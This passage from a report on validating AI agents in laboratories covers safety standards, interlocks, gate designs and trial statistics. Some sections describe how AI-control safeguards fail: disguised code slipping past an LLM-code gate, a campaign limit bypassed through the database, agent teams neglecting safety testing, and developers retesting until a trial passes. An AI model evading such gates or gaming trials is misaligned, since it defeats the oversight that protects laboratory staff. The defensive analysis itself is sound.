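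An agent that controlled a heating step would be in class A if it handled only brewer's yeast and in class C if it handled the SARS coronavirus. A sufficiently dependable temperature probe that the agent couldn't override might bring the class C agent down to class A. This is a sensible way to decide how much scrutiny an agent needs, but class C requires a detailed design, which nobody can write for the internal workings of a language model.

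The standard allows manufacturers to use "software of unknown provenance", meaning software that they buy or that lacks proper development records. In classes B and C, the manufacturer must specify what it needs from such software and review any published lists of known faults. A laboratory could do the same for a language model, but no list could cover all the ways a model might misread a request.

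### Qualifying a liquid handler

Drug manufacturers and many regulated laboratories must show that an instrument is fit for its job before they rely on it. This process, called qualification, usually has three stages. Suppose the example laboratory buys a new pipetting robot, or liquid handler.

During installation qualification, staff confirm that the right robot has arrived and is set up properly. They check its model, software version, power supply and calibration certificates, and whether it is level.

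Operational qualification tests the robot's functions across their working range. Staff might have it dispense 200 microlitres of water ten times and weigh each portion to find its volume, since a microlitre of water weighs about a milligram. If the portions average 197 microlitres with a standard deviation of 2, the robot delivers 1.5% too little and varies by about 1%. It passes if the laboratory had set a 2% limit for both. Staff repeat the test at the smallest and largest volumes. They also provoke faults, for example by loading an empty tube to see whether the robot raises an alarm.

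Performance qualification tests the laboratory's actual process, with its own reagents, plates and staff. A thick buffer clings to pipette tips, so a robot that dispenses water accurately may still deliver too little buffer. After a repair, a move or a software update, the laboratory decides which tests to repeat.

A robot that passed all three stages would still dispense the wrong volume if an agent told it to. Performance qualification comes closest to testing the agent, but it works best for a process that stays the same. Laboratories often accept three successful runs in a row, and an agent that got 10% of its runs wrong would pass that test 73% of the time.

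The EU is revising Annex 15, its rules on qualification. Ireland's medicines regulator, HPRA (2026), reports that inspectors adopted a concept paper in November 2025. The next step is to review comments, according to GMP Publishing's *European GMP Regulations*.

### Allowable error in clinical laboratories

Clinical laboratories also limit the error in the result itself. Before validating a method, a laboratory chooses an allowable total error, the largest difference from the true value that it will accept. Ideally, this limit depends on the size of error that could change a doctor's decision. In practice, many laboratories adopt the limits that regulators use to grade them. For blood glucose, the US limit is 8% or 6 milligrams per decilitre, whichever is greater.

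A common formula combines the method's bias, meaning its consistent error, with its random scatter:

total error = |bias| + 1.65 × standard deviation

If the true glucose level is 100 milligrams per decilitre, the limit is 8. A method with a bias of 2 and a standard deviation of 2 has a total error of 5.3, so it passes. With a standard deviation of 4, the total error would be 8.6 and the method would fail. Because of the factor of 1.65, a method with a total error of exactly 8 would still put about one result in 20 outside the limit, if the scatter follows a normal distribution.

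A laboratory run by an agent could set similar limits for volumes and temperatures. But the formula covers only ordinary measurement error. If someone swaps two tubes, the analyser can produce an accurate result for the wrong patient. Most of the errors that Carraro and Plebani found happened, like this one, before the analysis began.

In proficiency testing, an outside organisation sends the same samples to many laboratories without revealing the correct values, then compares their answers. US rules typically require five samples three times a year, and a laboratory usually has to get at least four of the five right. The laboratory must test these samples the same way it tests patients' samples.

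Proficiency testing can expose a mistake that affects all of a laboratory's own checks. A weakly positive sample would probably have revealed the wrong threshold at Immensa, the COVID-19 testing laboratory, but the fault lasted about six weeks, and testing rounds four months apart could easily have missed it. Occasional errors are even harder to catch. If one result in 1,000 is badly wrong, a year's 15 samples have about a 1.5% chance of including one.

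Laboratories that use agents could join a similar scheme, in which an outside body sends them all the same requests, some with a hidden hazard. Clinical schemes often use the average result from laboratories with similar equipment as the right answer. A scheme for agents would need to establish the right answers independently, because agents built on the same language model might all agree on the same dangerous plan.

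### Approving changes in advance

An AI supplier may replace its model every few months, while a liquid handler can stay the same for years. In the United States, a significant change to a medical device can require a new submission to the FDA. A predetermined change control plan lets the manufacturer describe certain changes in the original submission and make them later without submitting again.

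FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides the plan into three parts. The manufacturer describes the specific changes, explains how it will develop, test and release them, and assesses their benefits and risks. The second part must include pass criteria set in advance, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for Medical Devices* (2024). The FDA issued the current version of its guidance for AI-enabled devices in August 2025.

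Suppose a program detects skin cancer in photographs. Its plan might allow the manufacturer to retrain it for a new camera, provided it still detects at least 95% of cancers in a separate set of images. If the retrained program detects only 93%, or if the manufacturer also wants it to diagnose eczema, the plan does not cover the change and the manufacturer needs a new submission, as another law firm, Ballard Spahr (2025), explains.

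The FDA wants change control plans to contain only a few specific changes that the manufacturer can verify, according to King & Spalding's *Predetermined Change Control Plans (PCCPs) for Medical Devices*. A laboratory could write such a plan for adding a second heating block of the same model, but a plan to switch to whatever language model the supplier releases next would be too vague.

The guidance isn't binding, and it covers only medical devices. US law defines these mainly by their use in diagnosing, treating or preventing disease, so an agent that runs research experiments would fall outside the guidance.

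The FDA's broader guidance on AI-enabled devices is less settled. In January 2025, the FDA published a draft of *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, which covers devices from design to maintenance, and it has since put the final version on its B-list, the lower of its two priority groups. In August 2026, it published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, asking for views on how to assess their risks, evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards (FDA, 2026). The paper drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

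The FDA's discussion paper grades devices by how independently they act and how serious a wrong output would be, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). The Chamber, a business lobby, supports this approach but wants the FDA to refine it. The approach would also suit laboratories well. An agent working alone with yeast is very independent but can do little harm, while one working alone with *Salmonella* is very independent and can do serious harm. Requiring sign-off would reduce the second agent's independence but not the danger of the bacteria.

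### Europe's draft Annex 22

The EU has gone further towards a specific rule for AI with Annex 22, a proposed addition to its standards for manufacturing medicines. The European Commission and PIC/S, an international network of medicines inspectorates, published the draft in July 2025, and it received about 1,300 comments. In February 2026, the European Medicines Agency (EMA, 2026) expected to publish the final version by the end of the year. By June, the date had moved to early 2027, according to EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026).

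PIC/S's *Annex 22* applies to critical tasks, which directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. An AI model's acceptance criteria must be at least as high as the performance of the process it replaces, so the manufacturer has to know how well that process performs. For example, a factory can measure how many cracked vials its inspectors miss. A laboratory replacing human sign-off would have to measure how many serious errors its reviewers catch, which few laboratories have done.

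The manufacturer must also keep test data separate from the data used to develop the model. If it splits one collection into training and test data, the developers must never have had access to the test portion. The manufacturer must restrict and log access to the test data, keep no copies elsewhere, and record when and how many times it uses them. Staff who have seen the test data should not train the same model. If a small organisation can't avoid this, those staff must work alongside a colleague who has not seen the data.

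A laboratory can lock its own files, but it can't easily find out whether a language model's supplier trained it on the same published protocols. Another option in the draft is to collect the test data only after training has finished. Scientists could write new test requests after the supplier has stopped changing the model. If the model runs on the supplier's computers, they should use the requests only once, because the supplier might see them during the test.

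For critical tasks, the draft allows only models that stay fixed during use and always give the same output for the same input. This excludes models that keep learning, and the draft also explicitly excludes generative AI and large language models. In less critical tasks, a qualified person must remain responsible for checking that a generative model's output is suitable. Under the draft, a laboratory agent working without sign-off could therefore not be used for critical tasks.

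There is a strong case against using models that keep learning, because the model in use may no longer be the one that passed the test. Requiring a model to give identical outputs for the same input is harder to justify. This requirement does make testing easier, because if a model fails at random on one attempt in ten, a single test will miss the problem 90% of the time. But a model can give the same wrong answer every time, and identical outputs don't show how it will handle untested requests.

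Industry associations have asked the EMA to allow language models in critical tasks if manufacturers manage the risks well. Brendan Cuddy, who chairs the EMA's working group of inspectors, said in Cell & Gene's *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP* (2026) that the drafters were considering whether to judge models by their impact and safeguards instead of by type.

At a workshop on 30 June and 1 July, the EMA asked experts, among other things, what evidence would show that safeguards are reliable and whether some decisions are too critical for any combination of safeguards and oversight (EMA, *Multistakeholder workshop on expert contributions to artificial intelligence guidance development*, 2026). The final version may therefore permit some uses that the draft excludes.

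The draft also requires a manufacturer that tests a model less thoroughly because a person reviews its output to monitor that person's training and consistency. Sachin Bhandari, a compliance consultant, gives an example of why this matters in Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*. A client used an AI tool to rate the seriousness of manufacturing problems, and staff approved each rating. The tool was trained on data from a factory making sterile products, but the client also used it at a packaging site, where it rated every problem medium or low, including some that should have been high.

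Each rating looked plausible to the people approving it. The client noticed the pattern only after comparing several months of ratings from different sites, and now requires a formal assessment before anyone uses the tool at a new site. This is one consultant's account of an unnamed company, but it shows how people who approve outputs one at a time can miss an error that affects all of them.

### Fixing the rules before the trial

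A laboratory can follow these systems' order of work even where their detailed requirements don't fit. Before any testing, it should write down what the agent is for, more specifically than "microbiology." A description such as "heat inactivation of *Salmonella* in these plates, with this buffer and this heating block" would make it clear that a different organism needs a new assessment.

The laboratory should also decide in advance what counts as passing. If the A-Lab's researchers had agreed on a definition of a "new" compound beforehand, with help from outside chemists, they might have prevented much of the dispute over their results.

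Fixed criteria help only if the laboratory also limits repeat attempts. An agent's developer could adjust the agent and repeat a trial until it succeeded, much as Dugway's staff did with their anthrax samples. If an unsafe agent has a 20% chance of passing each trial, it has a 67% chance of passing at least one of five. Annex 22's requirement to investigate and justify every failure would make such retesting harder to hide.

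After the trial, the draft requires manufacturers to evaluate any change to the model, the surrounding system, the process or the physical objects that the model uses as input, and to justify any decision not to retest. For a laboratory agent, even a new type of plate could count as such a change. A supplier might also update a hosted language model without telling the laboratory, so change control has to start with a contract that fixes the model version.

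Laboratories can't copy the usual test sizes, which are too small to reliably detect rare errors. Annex 22 requires enough test data for "adequate statistical confidence" but gives no number. Clinical laboratories often compare a new method with an old one on about 40 patient samples, which can be enough to estimate the new method's bias. But an agent that made a serious error in one run in 1,000, a hundred times the example laboratory's threshold, would have a 96% chance of completing 40 runs without one.

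## How far can independent safeguards make up for an unreliable agent?

Engineers who design chemical plants assume that the control system will sometimes fail. If the controller lets a reactor overheat, a separate temperature sensor triggers a separate valve to cut off the feed. The plant can then be safe even if its controller makes mistakes that would be intolerable without this backup. A laboratory could likewise put an independent safeguard between its agent and anything that could hurt someone.

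### Safety integrity levels

The main standard for such safeguards is IEC 61508. It deals with safety functions, each of which protects against a particular danger, for example by keeping a cabinet locked until its contents are harmless. Rausand, in *System Reliability Theory*, separates two kinds of requirement: what the function has to do, and how likely it is to do it satisfactorily. The standard grades the second in four safety integrity levels, or SILs:

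| Level | Chance of failing when needed | Chance of a dangerous failure per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 1 billion |

The middle column gives the probability of failure on demand for functions that have to act no more than once a year, such as an emergency shut-off. At SIL 2, this means at most one dangerous failure per 100 demands, according to Pepperl+Fuchs, a maker of industrial sensors. The last column applies to functions that act more often or all the time, such as the airflow control in a safety cabinet.

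To earn a level, the manufacturer has to achieve a low enough calculated failure rate, follow a sufficiently strict development process, and include a minimum amount of redundancy. The last two are required because the calculated failure rate doesn't cover design mistakes.

### Layers of protection

To decide which level a function needs, engineers often use layers of protection analysis, one of the methods in IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010). They estimate how often an event could start an accident, then multiply that frequency by the chance that each protective layer fails to stop it.

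In an example from ABB, a steam control failure could rupture a distillation column and cause a fire. With the existing layers of protection, which include a relief valve, such a fire is expected once in a million years. Adding a safety function that fails once in every 100 times it is needed reduces that to once in 100 million years.

Multiplying the layers' failure probabilities is valid only if the layers fail independently. Engineers also can't count a layer whose own failure started the accident. In a laboratory, an agent's double-checking of its own plans therefore doesn't count as a layer of protection against its errors.

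### Guidance on AI

Safeguards can themselves use AI, but the technical report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (ISO/IEC TR 5469, 2024) notes that mature safety standards don't cover AI and that some forbid it. The report distinguishes between AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect people from AI-controlled equipment, and AI as a tool for designing safety functions.

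Conventional safeguards around an AI agent are the easiest of these to justify today, because engineers can check ordinary software against a written specification.

TR 5469 gives guidance but imposes no obligations, according to the testing company Nemko. Part 1 of its planned successor, TS 22440, would set requirements for use alongside existing safety standards, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*. Part 3 of the successor, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, contains examples and was still a committee draft when comments closed on 11 April 2026. A laboratory that wants to use an agent now must therefore rely mainly on the existing safety standards.

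### An interlock for the example laboratory

The example laboratory's threshold is one serious error in 100,000 runs. Suppose the laboratory adds an interlock that keeps plates locked in a safety cabinet until sensors confirm that the bacteria have had the right treatment. If the interlock fails once in every 100 times it is needed, it stops 99% of serious errors. The agent could then make one serious error in 1,000 runs, 100 times as many as before, without putting anyone at greater risk. The interlock has to be new because the threshold already allows for the laboratory's existing barriers.

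This makes the agent's task much easier, and the laboratory can check the interlock directly by triggering it hundreds of times.

But an agent at the new limit would make ten serious errors a year. Suppose the interlock breaks once every 50 years on average, without anyone noticing, and staff test it once a year. A broken interlock would go undetected for about six months, so it would be out of action 1% of the time, as the calculation assumes. About five serious errors would get through during those six months. IEC 61508 treats functions that act more than once a year differently because an annual test may come too late. Testing every month would cut the chance that the interlock is broken when needed to about 1 in 1,200.

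The calculation also assumes that the interlock guards against every kind of serious error. The *Salmonella* protocol had four possible class 3 failures, and a temperature probe would detect only one of them, a heating block that was too cool. If all four were equally common, an interlock that relied on the probe alone would raise the permitted error rate only to about 1 in 75,000.

### When one mistake defeats both

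Suppose the agent sets the target temperature, and the interlock unlocks the cabinet once a probe has measured that temperature for ten minutes. If the agent writes 45°C instead of 95°C, the heater warms the plate to 45°C, the probe measures it accurately, and the cabinet opens with live *Salmonella* inside.

The interlock has no broken parts and would pass every test of its sensor and lock, but it would still fail every time the agent made this mistake. ISO/IEC calls this a systematic failure, meaning one that has a definite cause and that only a change to the design, the procedures or something similar can remove.

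If 5% of the agent's serious errors defeat the interlock in this way, and the interlock fails on 1% of the rest, the share that gets through is:

0.05 + (0.95 × 0.01) = 0.0595

The permitted error rate is then 1 in 100,000 divided by 0.0595, or about 1 in 6,000. That is nearly six times stricter than the 1 in 1,000 that seemed acceptable before. Buying a better interlock hardly helps:

| Serious errors that defeat the interlock | Limit if the interlock otherwise fails 1 time in 100 | Limit if it otherwise fails 1 time in 1,000 |
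|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 1% | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 1,100 |
| 5% | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,100 |
| 20% | 1 in 21,000 | 1 in 20,000 |

Duplicate hardware has a similar problem. The same corrosive liquid can make two identical valves stick, so a draft of IEC 61508 (IEC, 1997) included a factor, β, for failures with a common cause.

Adding more interlocks doesn't solve the problem either. Two independent interlocks that each fail once in 100 demands would both fail once in 10,000. By simple multiplication, an agent could then make a serious error in every tenth run, and an error would get past both interlocks in only one run in 100,000. Nobody should accept an agent that makes serious errors that often. If 1% of the errors defeated both interlocks, keeping to one uncaught error per 100,000 runs would bring the agent's limit back to about one serious error in 1,000 runs.

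Removing the shared causes is more effective. A biosafety officer could set the temperature for each organism in a controller that the agent cannot change. The agent could still write 45°C, but the cabinet would stay locked. The interlock should also measure the sample directly instead of relying on the agent's record.

The 5% is an assumption, and a laboratory would have to measure its own figure. It could deliberately give the agent wrong information, using harmless samples, and count how often the resulting errors get past a working interlock. If five out of 100 such errors got through, the true share could be from about 2% to 11%.

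### Safe-SDL

Several groups have designed safeguards specifically for laboratories with AI agents. *Safe-SDL* (Zhang, Que and colleagues, 2026) proposes the most ambitious design, for self-driving laboratories. It is meant to ensure that a command that is valid as code is also safe to carry out.

The first safeguard is a set of operating limits, written as mathematical conditions on temperatures, pressures, positions and materials. The laboratory may operate only while it satisfies all of them.

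The second corrects unsafe commands in real time, using a method from control theory called a control barrier function. The function, *h*, is positive when the system is safe and zero at the edge of danger. The controller makes the smallest change to each command that keeps the system safe. Suppose a reactor must stay below 100°C, so *h* is 100 minus the temperature. A simple rule might limit heating to 0.1 × *h* degrees per minute. At 60°C the limit is 4 degrees per minute, so a request for 3 goes through unchanged. At 90°C the limit is 1 degree per minute, so the controller reduces the same request to 1. At 100°C it allows no heating.

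This method works well if engineers have a good model of the system and the controls can act quickly enough. For example, a heater that stays hot after someone switches it off could still push the reactor over the limit. The method also suits temperatures and robot arms much better than sample identities, because whether a tube contains *Salmonella* can't be adjusted by small amounts.

The third safeguard borrows from databases, in which a bank transfer either goes through completely or not at all. The agent submits a request, and the software reserves the equipment, simulates the action, checks the simulated result against the limits, carries out the action and confirms that it worked. If a check fails, the software stops and tries to return to the previous state. It can cancel an equipment reservation, but it can't undo some physical events, such as a spill.

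Zhang and colleagues illustrate the approach with an agent that tries to add a catalyst all at once. The simulation predicts a jump to 300°C, so the software rejects the command, and the agent adds the catalyst drop by drop over 30 minutes instead. *Safe-SDL* presents this as a real intervention but leaves empirical results from deployments to future versions of the paper. The design is useful, but it does not yet provide a failure rate that a laboratory could use in the calculation above.

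### What a simulation missed

Google researchers have tested some of these ideas on a pipetting robot, using only food dye and water. Their system, VERID, keeps a virtual copy of the laboratory and simulates every block of commands before the robot carries it out (Delley, Coller and colleagues, 2026, *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories*).

The simulation caught an agent trying to lower eight pipette tips into a trough. The tips needed 72.0 mm and the trough was 71.2 mm long, so the agent used seven instead.

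But it missed what the liquids did. In one experiment, the agent was supposed to halve a dye's concentration at each step in a series. Dense dye settled at the bottom of the wells, and the robot carried about 70% of it forward each time instead of 50%. For most of the dyes, each step diluted the liquid only 1.4 to 1.5 times. At 1.45 times per step, ten steps would dilute a sample about 41-fold instead of 1,024-fold, leaving it 25 times too concentrated. This is a class 1 error with dye but could be class 3 with a live virus.

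The agent noticed that the measurements were wrong and suspected poor mixing. A person then found the physical causes by watching a video of the wells. In a second experiment, the agent worked out on its own that dye clinging to the pipette tips had distorted its results. Checking measurements after an experiment can therefore find errors that a simulation misses, but for a dangerous sample the check has to come before anyone handles it.

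### The trapped-ion gate

The most thoroughly tested safeguard comes from quantum physics. In *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code*, Wang, Qi and colleagues (2026) let an agent write programs for an apparatus that traps charged atoms and manipulates them with lasers. Every command has to pass through a software gate, which forwards it only if it has a single-use authorisation tied to its exact contents.

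The gate first checks the program for forbidden kinds of code. It then runs the program in a simulation and compares every voltage, frequency and pulse with limits people have set for each device. A person must approve the most sensitive actions. The gate contains no language model, so a persuasive explanation from the agent can't influence it.

Wang and colleagues attacked the gate with 1,932 scripts and about 250 tests of its internal workings. It approved all 631 legitimate calibration scripts in the set and blocked every intended action that exceeded a configured limit, even when a script built up the excess over many repetitions.

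They also found three gaps that remain open. Someone can disguise forbidden code so that the first check misses it. The simulation doesn't reproduce every feature of the devices. A separate tool can run a file before the gate has reviewed it. The first gap matters most if an agent is trying to get around the gate, but the other two could also let an honest mistake through.

Another weakness is that the simulation always sets a light detector's count to zero, so when a program's next step depends on a measurement, the simulation follows only one path. The gate is designed to reject such programs, but it can't recognise all of them. This matters in biology, where an agent might easily write "if the culture is cloudy, dilute it; otherwise, move it to the bench". A simulation that always treated the culture as cloudy would never check the move.

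The people who set the limits can make mistakes too. If they tighten a limit but forget to cancel earlier approvals, an old script can still run under the old limit. Wang and colleagues describe the gate as blocking devices for which nobody has set limits, but they also state, in their list of its boundaries, that undeclared channels pass. A laboratory would need to settle this point before relying on the gate.

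The gate checks whether a program is safe for the hardware, but not whether the experiment makes sense. A similar gate in a biology lab could prevent the agent from running a centrifuge too fast, but not from loading it with the wrong organism.

The physicists used a simpler safeguard for some of the most hazardous equipment. The agent has no connection to the oven that supplies the atoms, so it can't misuse the oven by mistake, whatever code it writes.

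### An agent with a fixed budget

*Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* provides evidence from ordinary use. Its agent chose chemical measurements within limits that a researcher had approved, and once worked for 8 hours and 27 minutes without a message from the researcher. During the campaign, software refused or deferred 12 of the agent's 465 tool calls. One was an attempt to inject a sample before the researcher had enabled the agent. Most of the others were duplicate requests or conflicts over a busy instrument.

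These refusals show that the checks work, but none of them stopped a dangerous experiment. The checks control which actions reach the instrument but don't assess whether the chemistry is hazardous. Nobody tested the emergency stop.

The campaign also showed that the limits could be bypassed. About 20 minutes after approving a budget of 20 injections, the researcher wanted 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the change was made in the database without going through the approval step. A person had asked for this change, and it was harmless. But if a laboratory's staff regularly need to bypass a safeguard to do their work, the safeguard will eventually fail to stop something harmful.

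### Errors that no interlock can sense

An interlock can respond only to something it can measure. Many dangerous mistakes leave every physical reading normal:

| Error | What an interlock can check | What it would still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Too little buffer | Weight of the plate | The same weight of the wrong buffer |
| Too little heat | Temperature of the sample | An organism that survives that temperature |
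| Swapped racks | Barcodes | The right barcode on the wrong tube |
| Incompatible chemicals | Whether both bottles are on the robot | An ingredient missing from the label |
| Live sample sent to the bench | A record of inactivation | A record that is wrong |

A mislabelled sample is the hardest case because the scanner, the agent and the interlock all rely on the same label and so fail together. If someone puts a harmless strain's label on a tube of *Salmonella*, the scanner reads the label correctly, the agent plans correctly for the harmless strain, and the interlock applies the correct rules for that strain.

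A DNA test could identify the organism but not show whether the bacteria were alive, since dead bacteria contain DNA too. Growing a sample can show this, but it takes days and can miss a few survivors, as happened with Dugway's anthrax shipments. A laboratory could lock plates away until the result arrived, but this would slow the fast cycle of experiments that makes an agent attractive.

A laboratory can also limit the damage from a wrong label. If the robot's freezer contains only organisms that are safe on an open bench, a mix-up between two of them won't infect anyone, but a person then has to control what goes into the freezer. For work with pathogens, the laboratory could keep everything in the biosafety cabinet, even samples labeled as dead.

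### Can a second AI be the safeguard?

An AI reviewer could catch problems that no sensor can detect, such as a heating step that is too short for the organism. Unlike a human reviewer, it wouldn't get tired after 40 plans. But it may miss the same problems as the agent, especially if both use the same language model.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) studied how teams of agents handle safety. In one task, a manager agent and eight programmer agents, all using the same model, built software to decide which hospital patients needed treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions asked for software that caught at least 95% of cases and kept costs low, but it was impossible to do both. The researchers compared the team's software with software a single agent built.

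The teams usually did worse than single agents. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the team's software had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably close the gap, even when they were instructed to look for safety problems in the whole system.

The main reason seems to be that no agent took responsibility for the whole job. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished software, notice that it was missing patients, and try to fix it. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. They explained less of the gap in a second task, recommending news articles, where Mythos Preview's team was only 3 points worse than the single agent.

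The most reliable remedy was to put one agent in charge of safety, with the power to change any part of the software, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements first. A laboratory with several agents could copy this by making one agent responsible for the safety of the entire run and letting it stop the run.

But in the software tasks, the remedy mostly brought teams back to about the level of a single agent. The experiments therefore don't support assuming that an AI reviewer would stop 99% of serious errors, as the interlock does. They are also limited as evidence about laboratories, because Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, on software and consulting-proposal tasks, and the software tasks forced a choice between safety and another goal. A reviewer might be much better at catching a wrong volume, such as 20 microlitres instead of 200.

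Using a reviewer model from another company should reduce the overlap between its errors and the agent's, but a wrong label would still lead both models to the same error. Giving the reviewer different information may help more. It could compare the plan with camera images, freezer records and the weight of the plate, without seeing the agent's explanation of why the plan is safe.

The laboratory would also need to test the reviewer on errors the agent actually makes, because a reviewer could catch 99% of randomly altered volumes but only half of the agent's own mistakes. Until a laboratory has such evidence, it should treat the agent and its AI reviewer as one system and measure how often serious errors get past both. If that happens in one run in 6,000, that is the rate to compare with the limit the interlock allows.

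## How many trials does it take to show that failures are rare?

The example laboratory can accept one serious error in 100,000 runs, or one in 1,000 if an interlock stops 99% of such errors. Suppose it tests an agent while people still sign off on every run, and the first 500 plans contain no serious error. This would not show that the agent meets even the looser limit. An agent that made a serious error in one run in 1,000 would have a 61% chance of the same result, and one with five times that error rate would still have an 8% chance.

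### The zero-failure bound

If each run has a chance *p* of a serious error and the runs are independent, the chance of *n* runs without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper confidence bound is the value of *p* at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Solving for *n* gives *n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*). For a limit of 1 in 1,000, the answer is 2,995 runs.

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is about −*p*, so *n* is roughly 3/*p*. After *n* clean runs, the upper bound on the error rate is therefore roughly 3/*n*. The 500 clean runs show only that the error rate is below about 1 in 167.

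| Limit on serious errors | Clean runs needed | Time at the example laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | Eight working days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | Under four months |
| 1 in 6,000 | About 18,000 | Nearly two years |
| 1 in 100,000 | About 300,000 | 30 years |
| 1 in 10 million | About 30 million | 3,000 years |

The limit of 1 in 6,000 applies if 5% of serious errors defeat the interlock and it fails to stop 1% of the rest, so about 6% get through. The limit of 1 in 10 million is one the laboratory might borrow from aviation for class 4 errors. Without an interlock, the trial would take many times longer than the agent would be in use.

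*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that "95% confidence" means that if the true failure rate were above the bound, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5%. It doesn't mean that the agent has a 95% chance of being safe. If a laboratory tested 100 agents whose failure rates were all slightly above the bound, about five would pass.

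### Good agents often fail the test

A single serious error ends the 2,995-run trial. The laboratory could instead plan a longer trial that tolerates one error. The chance of seeing either no errors or one must then be 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ + *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05

For a limit of 1 in 1,000, this requires about 4,740 runs.

The longer trial is just as strict with bad agents but kinder to good ones. An agent that makes one serious error in 2,000 runs has half the permitted error rate, yet it would fail the 2,995-run test 78% of the time. Statisticians call the chance that a good system passes the power of the test:

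| Errors allowed | Runs | Chance of passing at half the permitted rate | Chance of passing at a tenth of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 4,740 | 31% | 92% |
| 2 | 6,300 | 39% | 97% |
| 3 | 7,750 | 46% | 99% |

If an agent makes serious errors at half the permitted rate, a test that passes it at least 80% of the time would need about 19,400 runs and would have to allow up to 12 serious errors. The runs would take almost two years, and the laboratory would have to use harmless stand-ins for the pathogens or keep a person checking every plan. To have a 90% chance of passing the shortest test, an agent must make serious errors at about 1/28 of the permitted rate.

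### Stopping when the results look good

Suppose a laboratory plans a zero-error test and the agent makes a serious error in run 1,800. The agent has failed, but the staff might be tempted to extend the test to 4,740 runs and use the one-error rule instead. If a second error occurred, they could extend it again to 6,300 runs, and so on.

Each rule alone would pass an agent with an error rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 only 5% of the time. But applying the rules one after another gives the agent several chances, so its probability of passing rises to 7.6% by the second check and about 11% by the fourth. If the laboratory never stopped checking, the agent would be certain to pass eventually, because at some check it would have few enough errors by luck.

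Anytime-valid methods let people check as often as they like without losing the guarantee. One way to understand them is as a bet. The laboratory starts with an imaginary £1 and bets against the claim that the agent makes a serious error in at least one run in 1,000. Each clean run multiplies the money by 0.9999/0.999, or about 1.0009, and each serious error divides it by ten. If the agent's rate is exactly 1 in 1,000, the money stays the same on average:

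0.999 × (0.9999/0.999) + 0.001 × 0.1 = 1

If the agent is worse than that, the money shrinks on average, and a theorem by the mathematician Jean Ville limits the chance that it ever reaches £20 to one in 20. The laboratory can therefore check the money after every run and pass the agent as soon as the money reaches £20, with at most a 5% chance of passing an agent that is at or over the limit.

A perfect agent would pass after 3,327 runs, about 330 more than in the fixed test. Each error would add roughly 2,560 runs. The laboratory has to choose the multipliers before seeing the results, because otherwise it could pick multipliers that happened to make the agent pass.

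*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) uses Abraham Wald's sequential test, an older relative of this method, to check whether AI agents have become worse after a change. The test can return "pass", "fail" or "inconclusive", and it reduced the number of trials by 78%. But *AgentAssay* deals with much more common failures, such as a ten-point drop in an agent's success rate, which a test with a fixed number of trials can detect in about 100. For a limit of 1 failure in 1,000 runs, no valid test at 95% confidence can pass an agent after fewer than 2,995 runs, because an agent that fails at exactly that rate has a more than 5% chance of getting through any smaller number of runs without a failure.

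### Which runs count

These numbers all hold only if the test runs resemble real use. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, gives the example of a program that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs would measure 94% accuracy, while one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs would measure 86%. With Germany's actual ratio of cats to dogs, the accuracy is 90.7%. A laboratory can avoid this problem by drawing test requests at random from its real ones. It would still need enough runs with *Salmonella* to set a separate bound for them.

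The runs also have to be independent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) describes several reasons why software failures cluster. Similar inputs can trigger the same fault, one failure can corrupt the program's memory and cause others, and conditions can become steadily more difficult. A laboratory agent could have any of these problems, for example if it reused a bad template, recorded a sample in the wrong place or worked with an ageing instrument.

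Suppose the laboratory tests 100 protocols 30 times each, and the correlation between results for the same protocol is 0.2. Survey statisticians roughly adjust for such correlation by dividing the number of observations by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of repeats and *ρ* is the correlation. Dividing by 1 + 29 × 0.2 = 6.8, the 3,000 runs count as about 440 independent ones. If none failed, they would support an upper limit on the failure rate of about 1 in 150, instead of 1 in 1,000. However many times the laboratory repeated the same 100 protocols, the runs would never count as more than 500 independent ones, so it is much better to test more protocols.

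Salako and Zhao also find that a perfect record can sometimes justify less confidence than one with a few failures. A long clean record could mean that failures are rare, or that they come in clusters and the first cluster hasn't happened yet. A few isolated failures make clustering less likely.

### Errors that the scorer misses

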